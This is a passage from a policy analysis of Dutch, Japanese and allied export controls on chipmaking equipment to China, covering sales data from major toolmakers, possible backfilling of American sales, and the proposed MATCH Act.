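### Upgrades and the move to the EU list

A fixed technical limit lets a buyer purchase a permitted machine and then improve it. Staatscourant's *Regeling van de Minister voor Buitenlandse Handel en Ontwikkelingshulp van 13 januari* (2025) addresses one version of this problem by requiring a licence for equipment that makes a controlled immersion DUV machine at least 1 per cent faster. Chinese fabs had bought many of these machines before the controls. Because multi-patterning uses up machine hours, faster machines would let a fab make a larger number of advanced chips without buying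 new machines.

The same amendment covers computational lithography software, which predicts how a pattern will print and corrects the mask in advance. It also widens the 2023 Dutch control on machines for growing silicon crystal layers. That control applied only to machines that combined several features, including a way to keep the wafer in a near-vacuum or inert gas between steps. The 2025 text no longer requires that feature, which a supplier could have left out to escape the control.

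In September 2025 the European Commission added several of the Dutch items to Annex I. Staatscourant's *Regeling van de Staatssecretaris van Buitenlandse Zaken van 20 november 2025* (2025) removed them from the national list, because all EU countries now had to require a licence for them. The Commission's addition was a significant step, since CSIS had written earlier that year that the EU lacked the power to impose controls on chip technology. It probably also closed a possible route around the Dutch rule, which covered exports from the Netherlands out of the EU but not movements between member states.

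The EU list includes immersion DUV machines with an overlay of 1.50 nm or less. The 1970i and 1980i remain under Dutch control only, as do most of the items added in April 2025. National governments decide whether to grant each licence, even for machines on the EU list. The EU doesn't process applications, investigate companies or prosecute violations.

### Japan's 23 items

Japan used its 1949 Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Act. Article 48 lets the government require a licence to export goods, and Article 25 does the same for technology. The Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) published a draft on 31 March 2023, and the final rule took effect on 23 July. The first column of figures below comes from METI's *「輸出貿易管理令別表第一及び外国為替令別表の規定に基づき貨物又は技術を定める省令の一部を改正する省令」等の改正の概要について* (2023), and the additions from METI's *外為法の安全保障貿易管理に係る改正（重要・新興品目等）* (2025).

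| Production step | Items controlled from July 2023 | Main additions from May 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Deposition | 11 | Five more kinds of machine |
| Lithography | 4 | Upgrades for immersion DUV machines; machines that stamp a pattern instead of projecting it |
| Etching | 3 | Three more kinds of machine, including ones for very deep, narrow holes |
| Cleaning | 3 | Machines that dry wafers with carbon dioxide or by sublimation |
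| Heat treatment | 1 | Machines that heat a wafer above 1,000°C for under two milliseconds |
| Inspection and measurement | 1 | Machines that find defects of 21 nm or less, or measure overlay |
| Adding charged atoms | 0 | Plasma doping machines |

Japan's strongest market is coating and developing machines, which Tokyo Electron dominates, but the 2023 list controlled only the models designed for EUV, according to CISTEC's *半導体製造装置 23品目の貨物等省令追加に関する省令改正案の概要* (2023), a summary by the Japanese body that helps companies follow export rules. Chinese fabs have no EUV machines to use them with. Controlling these models might slow a future Chinese EUV production line, but would do little to stop SMIC from making advanced chips with immersion DUV. The inspection entry similarly covered machines for checking EUV masks.

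Japan's controls on deposition machines, however, went further than those of the United States. CISTEC calculated that one of the 11 Japanese entries alone covered at least 95 per cent of the deposition machines in the category that the United States had created in October 2022. The other ten entries described machines outside that category. This is some evidence for the Japanese government's claim that it had not simply copied the American rules.

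METI revised seven of the 23 entries in September 2024, including the one for immersion DUV machines. METI's *外為法の安全保障貿易管理に係る省令等改正* (2024) gives the aim as a "level playing field" with other countries' controls. The changes took effect one day after the Dutch added the 1970i and 1980i. METI also added scanning electron microscopes for imaging chips, and technology for making gate-all-around transistors, an advanced type.

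The May 2025 changes extended Japan's controls to more etching machines by revising two figures in an existing entry on the control list. The entry had covered certain machines if their gas valves switched in under 300 milliseconds and if they could set the temperature separately in at least 20 zones under the wafer. METI changed these figures to 500 milliseconds and ten zones, so slower machines with simpler temperature control also needed a licence.

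By 2025 the Dutch and Japanese lists were very similar. Both cover machines that find defects of 21 nm or less and machines that measure overlay to within 0.5 nm, and both set the limit for speed upgrades at 1 per cent. The Dutch also dropped a near-vacuum condition on crystal-growing machines, and Japan dropped the same condition eight weeks later. Given these matches, officials almost certainly shared drafts or worked from a common source, even though each government published its rules as a national measure.

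### Leaving China out of the text

Neither the Dutch nor the Japanese rules name China. EU law gave the Dutch government little choice. German officials told CSIS that they would need a sanctions regime to restrict exports to a single country, and EU sanctions require every member government to agree. Article 9 lets a member state act alone, but the Dutch and German governments use it to require licences for every destination outside the EU.

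Japan seems to have had more freedom. In 2019 it removed South Korea from its list of trusted trading partners and required individual licences to send certain chipmaking chemicals there. That suggests Japan could have singled out China in 2023 but chose not to.

Although the wording is neutral, officials can still treat buyers differently when they decide on licence applications. The Dutch trade minister, Liesje Schreinemacher, said in April 2023 that the government considers the destination and the final user in every case. Japan makes part of the distinction in advance by letting exporters use a simpler bulk licence for 42 countries and territories (the Wassenaar members other than Russia and Japan itself, plus Taiwan and Singapore). Exporters need an individual licence for about 160 others, including China.

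An exporter still has a better chance of approval than under an American presumption of denial. Yasutoshi Nishimura, the Japanese minister responsible, said the rules were not an embargo and that Japan could approve a sale if it saw no risk of military use. According to CSIS, Reuters reported in July 2023 that Japan would not apply a presumption of denial. Two countries can therefore control the same machine but make different decisions about whether to allow its sale to a Chinese fab.

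### How the legal powers compare

The table uses CSIS's survey of each government's powers, published in March 2025. "WMD" stands for weapons of mass destruction.

| | Listing machines | Controlling by end use | Listing buyers | Restricting nationals' services | Reaching foreign-made goods |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Yes | Yes, including advanced chip production | Yes, on broad security and foreign policy grounds | Yes, including support for advanced chip production in China | Yes |
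| Netherlands | Yes, under Article 9 | WMD, some military uses and cyber-surveillance | No | WMD and some military uses | No |
| Germany | Yes, on its national list | WMD, some military uses and cyber-surveillance | No | WMD and some military uses | No |
| Japan | Yes | WMD and some military uses | WMD and some military uses | WMD | No |
| South Korea | Yes, but only in line with other countries | WMD and some military uses | Under UN sanctions | WMD | No |
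| Taiwan | Yes, including 12 categories for China | WMD | Yes, but more limited than the Entity List | Not under its export law | No |

All five allies can list machines, so their biggest disadvantage is in controlling machines that are not on a list. Suppose Tokyo Electron makes a general-purpose etcher that falls just outside Japan's technical limits. Japan has no rule against using it for advanced chips and, as of March 2025, had not publicly listed any Chinese chipmaker as a restricted buyer. Japanese law would therefore let Tokyo Electron sell the etcher to any SMIC fab, including the most advanced. The American Footnote 5 rule would otherwise cover a sale to a fab with that designation, but BIS exempts Japanese companies shipping from Japan.

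Kevin Wolf, a former head of export administration at the US Commerce Department, predicted this problem in testimony to the Senate in February 2023. He added that the allies would not have special controls on goods for making chipmaking equipment in China. A Dutch or Japanese company could therefore sell an unlisted part to a Chinese toolmaker when its American competitor could not.

### Missing authority and choice

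The lack of a foreign direct product rule in allied law leaves a gap that companies can use by moving production abroad. During Japan's 2019 dispute with South Korea, Japanese companies moved production of the controlled chemicals to their South Korean subsidiaries, where the Japanese licence requirement did not apply, according to a World Bank analysis that CSIS cites. A Japanese toolmaker could in principle do the same by making its tools in Malaysia. American rules cover some of those shipments, so the allies partly depend on the US rule to keep their own companies from avoiding national controls.

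The EU countries also lack a way to list buyers, except through sanctions. Japan, South Korea and Taiwan have lists, so the question for them is partly how widely they are willing or able to use them. Japan's list covers organisations linked to weapons of mass destruction or certain military uses. Japanese officials told CSIS they planned a separate list of buyers that might divert goods to a military.

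Much of the difference in controls on services comes from how governments interpret similar powers. The United States decided in October 2022 that helping China make advanced chips "could involve" support for weapons of mass destruction. This let it extend an existing restriction on American citizens to engineers servicing Chinese fabs. The allies also restrict services for such weapons, but don't think those restrictions cover making advanced chips. Yet the Dutch ministry's 2023 note listed weapons of mass destruction among the things advanced chips could help develop. The Dutch government already had much of the argument for restricting engineers, but chose not to use it that way. Its 2025 note refers more generally to unwanted military use.

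Until August 2024, South Korea's Foreign Trade Act allowed the government to list only goods that the established international export control bodies had agreed on. An amendment that month also allowed it to list goods under "the equivalent multilateral export control cooperation", which could include an informal arrangement like the one between the United States, Japan and the Netherlands. CSIS found in March 2025 that South Korea had still not restricted chipmaking equipment outside the established lists. The main reason was probably fear of losing business in China, where Samsung and SK Hynix invested more than $20 billion in factories in 2020 and 2021. South Korea has used a separate law, which protects 76 "national core technologies", to stop transfers to China that would hurt Korean companies.

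Germany has the same Article 9 power as the Netherlands, and its own law also permits controls to protect its essential security interests. In July 2024 it added wafer inspection and dry etching equipment to its national list, and officials told CSIS they did so to align with the United States. But Bloomberg had reported in March that Germany was reluctant when American officials asked it to block shipments of Carl Zeiss optical components to China. Germany appears to have had the legal power to block them and to have been unwilling to use it.

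Taiwan is unusual in naming China, which it classes as a restricted region for 12 categories of wafer-making equipment. Its export law doesn't control services, as the table shows, but other laws limit the help that Taiwanese citizens and companies can give the Chinese chip industry. People working on certain core technologies also need official approval to travel to China. Taiwan may therefore have stronger controls on its engineers than Japan or the Netherlands.

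### Whose decision it was

Dutch and Japanese ministers told their publics that they were acting on their own judgement. In the Dutch government's *Government publishes additional export measures for advanced semiconductor manufacturing equipment* (2023), Schreinemacher stressed that the government had considered the decision carefully and drafted the rule as precisely as possible to avoid disrupting chip production. The government called the policy "country-neutral" and said its unique position in the industry gave it an extra responsibility to prevent military use.

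When a reporter asked whether the rules were aimed at China, Nishimura said that Japan was adopting what it considered necessary and was not falling into line with the American measures of October 2022. The Japanese news agency Jiji nevertheless reported in *半導体規制、7月23日施行 対中輸出を念頭* (2023) that Japan had fallen into step with the United States. In its official outline, METI was less categorical than Nishimura, stating that it had taken other countries' latest controls on chipmaking equipment into account.

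The claim of an independent decision has some basis, at least in the Netherlands. In October 2020, more than two years before the January 2023 understanding, the Dutch defence ministry concluded in an internal memo that continued exports of advanced chip technology would make it more likely that a NATO country would one day have to defend itself against advanced weapons. But the ministry also noted in the memo that the United States had made an "emphatic appeal" to the Dutch not to export EUV technology to China. Dutch officials had their own security argument, but they developed it while the United States was already pressing them to act.

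## Checking what is still being sold

Officials have to compare the Dutch and Japanese control lists with actual sales to find out what companies still ship to China, and to whom. They can check machines, buyers, licence decisions, servicing, and parts sold to Chinese toolmakers. Public data are of limited help because toolmakers report revenue by country and customs offices record shipments by type of goods, usually without naming the customer.

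For its October 2025 report, the House Select Committee on the CCP spent 11 months collecting data directly from ASML, Tokyo Electron, Applied Materials, Lam and KLA, covering their financial years 2022 to 2024 and part of 2025. It found that Chinese customers spent $38 billion with the five firms in 2024, 66 per cent more than in 2022. China's share of the firms' combined revenue rose from about 25 per cent to 39 per cent. These totals are approximate, because the firms' financial years don't line up and the committee converted euros and yen at a single rate for the whole period. The committee did not investigate whether any company had broken the law.

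| Firm | Sales to China, financial year 2024 | Share of the firm's revenue |
|---|---|---|
| ASML | $11.6 billion | 36% |
| Tokyo Electron | $5.8 billion | 44% |
| Lam Research | $6.3 billion | 42% |
| Applied Materials and KLA | $14.3 billion | 38% |
| All five | $38 billion | 39% |

Caixin Global's *US House panel urges tighter curbs on chip equipment exports to China* (2025) gives the committee's percentages for ASML and Tokyo Electron, and 36 per cent for Applied Materials alone. The other figures for individual firms are calculated from the committee's report and from ASML's total revenue, given in Zacks' *ASML's Revenue Mix is Changing*. On these figures, the three American firms sold China about $21 billion of equipment and services, more than ASML and Tokyo Electron combined. American controls had restricted some of the three firms' sales to China but had not ended their business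 there.

China's share has since fallen. Lam earned about 26 per cent of its revenue there in its 2023 financial year and 42 per cent in 2024. It reported 43 per cent for July to September 2025 and 35 per cent for the following quarter, and the share was back to 26 per cent by April to June 2026 (Lam Research, 2026). China's share at ASML was 29 per cent in 2023, according to Caixin Global's *ASML expects China revenue drop following backlog fueled surge* (2026). Zacks reports that China's share of ASML's machine sales, which exclude servicing, fell from 41 per cent in 2024 to 33 per cent in 2025. In July to September 2026, China provided 23 per cent of ASML's total revenue, or about €2.7 billion, according to Huxiu's *每天净赚4亿，阿斯麦仍有烦恼* (2026).

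China's share of ASML's sales fell even though ASML's revenue from China rose slightly, from an average of about €2.5 billion a quarter in 2024 to €2.7 billion in late 2026. The share fell because demand for AI chips raised ASML's sales in Taiwan and South Korea much faster. Judging the controls from these figures therefore requires looking at the amount of money as well as the share.

### Machines

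If a control list leaves out a useful machine, buyers of the controlled models will probably order that machine instead. ASML's Chinese customers did this between 2023 and 2024. Their orders for the 2050i and 2100i, which the Netherlands had just restricted, dropped to zero, and their orders for the older 1980i nearly tripled. Fabs making older chips could still buy the 1980i freely. The House committee suspects that some buyers used it to make advanced chips, but gives no confirmed case.

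The committee also calculated how much of ASML's output went to China, counting machines rather than money.

| ASML machines sold to China, as a share of units | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immersion DUV | 26% | 45% | 70% |
| Dry lithography (older types) | 36% | 52% | 64% |
| All lithography, including EUV | 29% | 44% | 59% |

Some of these orders were part of the stockpiling that pushed up China's equipment imports in June and July 2023. China's share of ASML's revenue jumped to 46 per cent in the July to September quarter, when the Dutch rule took effect, according to Caixin Global. ASML could still ship some of the newly controlled machines under existing licences until the end of the year. *Throwing sand in the chips* (Bonnet, Ciani and Zaurino, 2026), a working paper from the European Commission's research service, found that China's equipment imports in December 2023 were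 nearly double those of December 2022. Chinese fabs had 11 months to buy between the January understanding and ASML's last shipments under those licences.

Some toolmakers instead told the committee that customers outside China had cut their spending in 2023, so they filled the gap with Chinese orders left over from 2021 and 2022. Both explanations are probably right. The slump elsewhere left ASML with machines to deliver, and the coming controls gave Chinese fabs a reason to take them quickly. But China's share of immersion machines rose to 70 per cent in 2024, when it should have fallen if the surge had been only a rush to beat the 2023 deadlines. Perhaps buyers expected the Dutch to restrict the 1980i next, which they did that September.

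Even if every ally copied the American machine list, much of the $38 billion in sales would remain legal, because the United States controls only about three dozen types of advanced equipment for all of China.

### Buyers

A toolmaker's published accounts don't show the effect of differences between lists of barred buyers, because sales to SMIC and sales to an unlisted carmaker's chip plant are both reported as revenue from China. The House committee, however, had the firms' sales by customer. It called a buyer "restricted" if it was on the Entity List, a Pentagon list of Chinese military companies, or a Treasury list that limits investment. This definition is broad, since only the Entity List directly restricts equipment sales.

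Sales by ASML and Tokyo Electron to buyers that were already restricted more than tripled between 2022 and 2024, reaching $2.98 billion for ASML and $1.23 billion for Tokyo Electron. The three American firms' sales to such buyers fell by 56 per cent, to $786 million. The Huawei-linked chipmaker PXW, which BIS put on the Entity List in December 2022, was among the 30 largest Chinese customers of both ASML and Tokyo Electron from 2022 to 2024, but not of any American toolmaker.

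The picture changes if one also counts buyers that the United States restricted later.

| Firms | Share of 2024 revenue from buyers already restricted | Share from all buyers restricted by February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| ASML and Tokyo Electron | 9% | 19% |
| Lam and KLA | 2% | 20% |

By the second measure, Lam and KLA depended on these buyers as much as their foreign competitors did. The American firms made most of these sales before BIS listed the buyers. Lam's sales to companies that were already restricted fell by about $900 million between 2023 and 2024, while its sales to companies that the United States would restrict by early 2025 rose by $2 billion. The committee infers that new companies, some linked to Huawei, were replacing the listed ones. Tokyo Electron's sales shifted in the same way, but by less.

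This left two gaps in the controls. Allied firms could sell to companies on the American list, and all five firms could sell to companies that BIS had not yet listed. The second gap was at least as large, and the United States could have closed its part of it without help from Japan or the Netherlands.

BIS listed several of the Huawei-linked buyers in December 2024. In the first months of 2025, sales by ASML and Tokyo Electron to restricted buyers appear to have fallen below their 2024 level but remained above their 2022 level. That period is too short to tell whether the two companies had changed their policy or had just delivered fewer machines than usual.

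### Licence decisions

Direct evidence of a gap in licence decisions would be one government refusing a sale and another approving a similar machine for the same fab. Governments rarely publish individual decisions, so outsiders usually have to infer a gap from revenue that stays high after a control takes effect.

The House committee obtained figures for American licences to supply SMIC and its affiliates, covering applications by two toolmakers that it did not name.

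| Outcome | First toolmaker, January 2021 to December 2024 | Second toolmaker, January 2021 to September 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 110 | 39 |
| Denied | 22 | 5 |
| Returned without action | 32 | 13 |
| Pending | 32 | 9 |
| Total | 196 | 66 |

BIS approved 83 per cent of the first toolmaker's applications and 89 per cent of the second's, not counting those it neither approved nor denied. The committee thinks the approvals were very likely for machines that make older chips, as BIS's permissive policy for SMIC allowed. The figures count applications, which can vary greatly in value, so they don't show how much equipment SMIC received. But they make it awkward for American officials to criticise allies for supplying SMIC, because BIS was licensing sales to the company the whole time it was asking allies to do more.

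### Servicing

Suppose an advanced SMIC fab has an etcher from Lam and a 1980i from ASML, and both break down. Lam needs a BIS licence to send an engineer or a part, and would probably not get one. ASML can send a Dutch or Chinese engineer without a US or Dutch licence, though it now needs Dutch permission to export a specially designed part. Tokyo Electron's engineers are in a similar position under Japanese law.

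Servicing is hard to track in public data. ASML's revenue from servicing and upgrading machines already in use reached €3.3 billion in July to September 2026, 68 per cent more than a year earlier, according to Huxiu. ASML attributed much of the growth to customers who wanted upgrades. The figure is worldwide and does not show how much came from Chinese fabs. Repair centres are a better clue. ASML's 2024 annual report highlighted seven, including one in Beijing that the company was reportedly expanding.

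The House committee found more direct evidence in ASML's applications for American licences. In 2023 and 2024 the company asked BIS for permission to send items to its Chinese repair subsidiaries and to SwaySure and SiEn, two chipmakers with links to Huawei. BIS had not approved any of these applications when the committee reviewed them. ASML needed American permission only for items under US jurisdiction, so it could still have serviced the two chipmakers' machines with parts from the Netherlands. The applications show that ASML wanted to maintain those machines, but not how much maintenance it did.

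The committee recommended closing this gap with an existing US rule against servicing illegally exported goods. BIS would announce that advanced Chinese fabs have probably acquired some of their equipment in violation of US controls, and foreign engineers would then need a licence to work on it. But the committee would allow exceptions for some lithography machines, because visiting engineers may help to ensure that nobody has moved or altered them. ASML makes much the same argument for continuing to service its machines.

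### Parts for Chinese toolmakers

Toolmakers often buy half or more of their components from other companies, according to the House committee. If foreign suppliers keep selling to Chinese toolmakers, a ban on finished etchers may lead China to import the components and assemble its own.

Customs data have a category for parts of chipmaking machines, but it doesn't distinguish a spare pump for a fab from one that a Chinese toolmaker will put in a new etcher. Growth in Chinese toolmakers' sales is a rougher sign that they are importing parts. Their share of China's equipment market rose from 6 per cent in 2020 to 14 per cent in 2023, but that could be due to imported parts, better Chinese parts, or fabs choosing local machines for fear of losing foreign supplies. CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls* adds that replacing foreign equipment was official Chinese policy before the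 American controls began, so some of the growth would have happened anyway.

The Shenzhen city government owns the toolmaker SiCarrier and also controls SwaySure and another chipmaker, PST, which all five foreign toolmakers supplied. Engineers at these fabs can learn how ASML's and Lam's machines perform, which could help SiCarrier in its effort to build replacements. In 2025 SiCarrier sought $2.8 billion for a quarter of one subsidiary. Another subsidiary has reportedly built a prototype DUV lithography machine, which SMIC was testing when the committee wrote its report.

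Lithography still seems to be the hardest machine for China to copy. The committee found that Chinese toolmakers were trying less efficient designs because they could not get optics as good as Zeiss's. Caixin's *光刻机巨头ASML三季度营收创新高 开始接洽2030年订单* (2026) reports that ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, said in October 2026 that Chinese lithography companies had not made significant progress and lacked motivation. Fouquet has an obvious interest in reassuring ASML's investors. In July 2026, a rumour of a Chinese breakthrough in DUV had briefly lowered the shares of ASML and Applied Materials by about 7 per cent, according to Huxiu.

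### How much of the increase was backfilling?

ASML and Tokyo Electron could have sold more to restricted buyers because American firms sold less, or because those buyers wanted more equipment overall. One way to tell is to compare each group of firms' 2024 sales with what they would have been if all the firms' sales had grown at the same rate since 2022.

According to the committee's figures, the American firms' sales to restricted buyers fell by 56 per cent to $786 million, which implies sales of $1.79 billion in 2022. ASML and Tokyo Electron more than tripled their sales to $4.21 billion, so they started from at most $1.40 billion. Total sales therefore rose by at least about 57 per cent, from at most $3.19 billion to $5.00 billion.

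| Sellers | 2022 | 2024 | 2024 if all had grown equally | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American firms | $1.79 billion | $0.79 billion | $2.80 billion | −$2.01 billion |
| ASML and Tokyo Electron | $1.40 billion | $4.21 billion | $2.20 billion | +$2.01 billion |

Of the $2.81 billion increase for ASML and Tokyo Electron, about $0.8 billion matches the general growth in sales and $2 billion reflects a shift away from American firms.

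The $2 billion overestimates backfilling, because most of these sales were ASML's, and its lithography machines have no American rivals. Any backfilling in these figures must have come almost entirely from Tokyo Electron, whose total sales to restricted buyers were $1.23 billion. If those sales also tripled, they started at $0.41 billion, and general growth would have raised them to $0.64 billion. That leaves about $0.6 billion of possible backfilling.

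Even this figure is uncertain, because of two problems with the data. The United States added buyers to its lists during the period, so some of the apparent growth comes from sales to existing customers that it had newly restricted. A footnote in the committee's report also contradicts the main text, and appears to show that American sales to already-restricted buyers grew by 16 per cent instead of falling by 56 per cent. With the footnote's number, the estimate of Tokyo Electron's possible backfilling drops to about $0.2 billion. Neither version includes smaller Japanese and Dutch suppliers, such as Screen and ASM International, or sales to unrestricted buyers. Tokyo Electron probably replaced some American machines at restricted fabs, but that explains only a small part of the increase in allied sales.

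### An econometric estimate

Bonnet and colleagues looked at the whole Chinese market, using monthly trade data from January 2017 to August 2024. They compared exports to China of products the United States had restricted with exports of the same products to other countries, and with exports to China of chip-related products it had not restricted. If Japanese exports of restricted equipment to China grew faster than both comparison groups, the researchers attributed the extra growth to the American controls. They also adjusted for changes in each exporter's total supply of a product and in its overall trade with each destination.

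The model estimates a 66 per cent increase, worth about $11.45 billion a year, for equipment from the EU, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, Malaysia and Taiwan. The percentage comes from a coefficient of 0.508 on a logarithmic scale (e^0.508 − 1).

| Exporter | Estimated change in equipment exports to China |
|---|---|
| EU | +139% |
| Singapore | +94% |
| Japan | +65% |
| South Korea and Malaysia | No significant change |
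| Taiwan | −38% |
| United States | No significant change |

The average falls to about 37 per cent when Bonnet and colleagues control more strictly for changes in Chinese demand, though they can't remove the effect of those changes completely. If the Chinese government was subsidising purchases of the same machines that the United States was restricting, the model would count some of that spending as an effect of the controls. The trade data also can't distinguish a restricted immersion machine from an old dry one, because a single code covers most machines for making chips.

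The American result is the most surprising. If US equipment exports to China didn't fall measurably, most of the allied increase can't simply have replaced lost American sales. An estimate from October 2022 supports this. The research firm Rhodium Group expected the new rules to cost American toolmakers $1.4 billion to $3 billion in immediate Chinese sales, according to Lin's article *Rhodium* in the trade publication DIGITIMES. Even if foreign firms had captured all of those sales, they would account for only 12 to 26 per cent of the $11.45 billion increase.

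Stockpiling could explain much of the rest. The increase became strong about eight months after the controls. For the October 2022 controls, that was June 2023, when Chinese fabs were rushing to buy before the Japanese and Dutch rules took effect. The estimated effect was also much larger after the second set of equipment controls in November 2023 (74 per cent) than after October 2022 (28 per cent). Bonnet and colleagues acknowledge that fear of further restrictions probably contributed, but their method can't separate its effect from substitution. The American controls would have caused the purchases either way, but stockpiling should fade once buyers have what they need, while backfilling can continue for years.

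The Singaporean figure may overstate the gain for foreign suppliers. Customs data record where a machine was shipped from, and American toolmakers have factories in Southeast Asia, so an etcher that an American firm builds in Singapore counts as a Singaporean export. Exports of restricted types of equipment to Southeast Asia also rose, by roughly half as much as exports to China. The study suggests that some of this equipment may have gone on to China, though new factories in Southeast Asia would produce the same pattern.

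### Evasion, or a smaller promise?

Some people in Washington see these sales as evidence that allies are undermining the controls. CSIS's *The Double-Edged Sword of Semiconductor Export Controls* describes toolmakers in third countries using the American restrictions to win Chinese business, and the House committee wrote that their sales "frustrated the purpose" of restricting Chinese companies. The Dutch and Japanese governments may instead have agreed to less than Washington wanted and done what they agreed to do.

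Most of the evidence supports the second reading. When the Netherlands restricted ASML's best immersion machines, Chinese orders for them fell to zero. An ally that wanted to evade the controls would have kept granting licences. The growth came from machines that neither ally had restricted at the time, and from buyers that only the United States had listed. The committee praised the Dutch for withholding EUV and noted that both governments go beyond a list of machines by restricting some specified tools according to who will use them.

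The main reason for doubt is the scope of the promise in the January 2023 understanding not to let companies sell China substitutes for restricted American equipment. Tokyo Electron's sales to PXW and similar buyers look like a breach if the promise covered any machine an American firm could no longer sell to a particular fab, but they may not be if it covered only the 11 or so types of advanced machine that the United States had banned for the whole country. Outsiders can't tell which reading is right without seeing the terms.

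Some allied companies may also have broken the rules, since the committee did not look for violations. Smuggling is a separate route that sales figures would mostly miss. But if the main problem is that the allies agreed to narrower restrictions, more inspectors would do little to reduce these sales. The United States would need to get the allies to restrict more machines, buyers and services, which is the aim of the MATCH Act.

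### What Chinese factories can now make

SMIC can make 7 nm chips and, at high cost, 5 nm chips. But the House committee found that its capacity for advanced processors had grown only slightly since 2020, and that Chinese companies had a low single-digit share of the world market for them. Their share was somewhat higher in memory. The DRAM maker CXMT has advanced enough that news of its latest technology pushed down chip stocks from Seoul to Philadelphia in October 2026, Huxiu reports.

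Estimates of Huawei's AI chip production vary widely. American officials thought the company would make no more than 200,000 of its Ascend AI chips in 2025. Press reports implied the equivalent of 250,000 of its best model at the time, the 910C, and another analysis cited by the committee put the number at 800,000. Even the highest estimate is less than 6 per cent of the over 14 million AI chips that American companies were expected to produce and deploy in the United States that year, many of them at least twice as powerful as Huawei's.

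The gaps in the controls explain some of this output, but it is hard to say how much. SMIC could already make 7 nm chips before the equipment sales of 2023 and 2024. Those sales could have helped it make more of them, since Chinese fabs were buying most of ASML's immersion machines by 2024. No published data show how many of those machines ended up on advanced production lines.

More lithography machines might not have produced many more AI chips, because high-bandwidth memory, the fast stacked DRAM that AI processors need, was scarce. The analysis behind the 800,000 figure attributes it to a stockpile of this memory and projects that production would drop to about 300,000 in 2026 if the shortage continued. Equipment sales matter for memory too, because four of the five toolmakers supplied CXMT, which was planning to make high-bandwidth memory. The committee asserts that advanced chip production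 in China would "grind to a halt" without the five firms' sales, but it doesn't estimate how quickly, or how long existing machines would keep running.

The connection is stronger for older chips. Most of the equipment China bought could legally be sold for making them, and China's share of world production rose. Bonnet and colleagues found no large or lasting fall in China's share of total chip output after the American controls, and think factories planned years earlier account for much of the growth in 2023. Their data don't separate older chips from advanced ones, so the controls may have held back China's most advanced production even as its total output grew.

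## Setting allies a deadline: the MATCH Act

The Netherlands and Japan had agreed to restrict less than Washington wanted, and they had no deadline for agreeing to more. In 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce under secretary who runs BIS, warned that the United States would act alone if its allies did not align their controls with American ones. On 2 April 2026 a bipartisan group in Congress introduced the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act to turn that warning into law. The bill would give allied governments 150 days to match American controls. After that, BIS would have to extend American controls to exports from any country that had not done so.

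CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems* names ASML, Nikon and Canon as the bill's main targets. The bill's stated goal is to close the gaps that let China buy advanced tools from suppliers outside the United States and put American toolmakers at a disadvantage.

### What the original bill covers

As introduced, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026) restricts some machines for every buyer in China and almost everything for certain Chinese factories.

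The country-wide ban applies to a machine or component if no Chinese company makes a comparable one in high volume, where "comparable" means comparable to the market leader's product. This is close to the test that a government would want to use in choosing what to withhold, because it leaves out machines that a Chinese fab could simply buy at home. Officials would draw up the list, but it would have to include:

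- equipment that already needs a licence to go anywhere in China
- all immersion DUV machines, however accurate their overlay
- etching and deposition tools for the vertical connections through stacked chips, which high-bandwidth memory needs
- etchers that work at very low temperatures, and machines that deposit cobalt.

The list would also cover everything under three Control List codes, including 3B993, unless officials removed it. The same ban would apply to Russia, Iran, North Korea and Cuba.

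The second restriction covers any factory in China that makes advanced chips, as well as any factory, whatever it makes, with links to SMIC, CXMT, YMTC, Huawei, the contract chipmaker Hua Hong or any Chinese toolmaker. A past owner, a joint venture or a research agreement counts as a link. Sellers could not send these factories anything that BIS could bring under the EAR. This includes any product with a chip presumed to come from American technology, even a Japanese vacuum pump with one controller chip.

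These provisions address most of the gaps that the House Select Committee on the CCP had described six months earlier. Allied toolmakers would no longer be able to supply companies that only the United States had listed. A Chinese chipmaker would gain little by opening a new subsidiary, and Chinese toolmakers would lose access to foreign parts.

The bill exempts existing foreign-owned factories in China, such as those of Samsung and SK Hynix. The exemption does not cover new factories, and it ends if the owner sells the factory. It reduces the bill's risk to South Korea, whose companies have invested heavily in China.

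The definition of a factory linked to a Chinese toolmaker has no geographical limit, so read literally, it would include an American plant belonging to Mattson Technology, which has a Chinese parent. The drafters probably did not intend this.

### From enactment to the deadline

Once the bill became law, BIS and the State Department would have to start talks with allied governments immediately. They would have 60 days to give Congress a list of the covered machines and factories, and would have to brief Congress on day 90. In that briefing, they would have to assess what incentives might persuade allies to join, though the bill provides no money for them.

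On day 150 the two agencies would have to certify that every allied country that makes covered equipment had put both kinds of restriction into force. An ally's rules could differ if they had "the same practical effect". The Netherlands, for example, would not have to name China in its regulations if it refused nearly all Chinese orders. American officials would then have to judge Dutch policy by its results, such as how many immersion machines ASML delivered.

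If any ally failed the test, the agencies would send Congress a list of the countries that had not complied. BIS would have to ban exports from those countries of the covered machines to China and of almost anything to the covered factories. It would also have to require a licence for servicing at the covered factories, with a policy of refusing applications.

The servicing rule is not limited to the listed countries. If Japan complied and the Netherlands did not, an engineer from Tokyo Electron would also need an American licence to repair an etcher at SMIC. BIS could lift the requirement for Japan afterwards, but the bill would not oblige it to.

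BIS could apply the machine ban by claiming jurisdiction over the finished machine, as it does under the foreign direct product rule, or by restricting what a toolmaker does with American components. For example, ASML's subsidiary Cymer makes lasers in California, and BIS could let Cymer keep supplying ASML on the condition that none of its lasers go into machines for China. ASML would then have to choose between its Chinese orders and its main source of lasers.

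An ally that changed its rules later could get the American controls lifted. If it then weakened its rules, BIS would have to reimpose the controls within 60 days.

### How the House committee softened the bill

Later in April, the House Foreign Affairs Committee took up a replacement text from Representative Michael Baumgartner of Washington state. The replacement, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026), kept the bill's structure but gave allies more time and narrowed the restrictions.

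| | Introduced bill | House substitute |
|---|---|---|
| List of machines and factories | Day 60 | Day 90 |
| Report to Congress on the talks | Day 90 | Day 120 |
| Deadline for allies | Day 150 | Day 240 |
| Longest extension, allowed once | 90 days | 60 days |
| Applications to export covered machines | Policy of denial | Presumption of denial |
| Applications to service machines | Policy of denial | Licence required, policy unclear |
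| Huawei and Hua Hong factories | All | Only those making advanced chips |
| Expiry | After five years | After five years |

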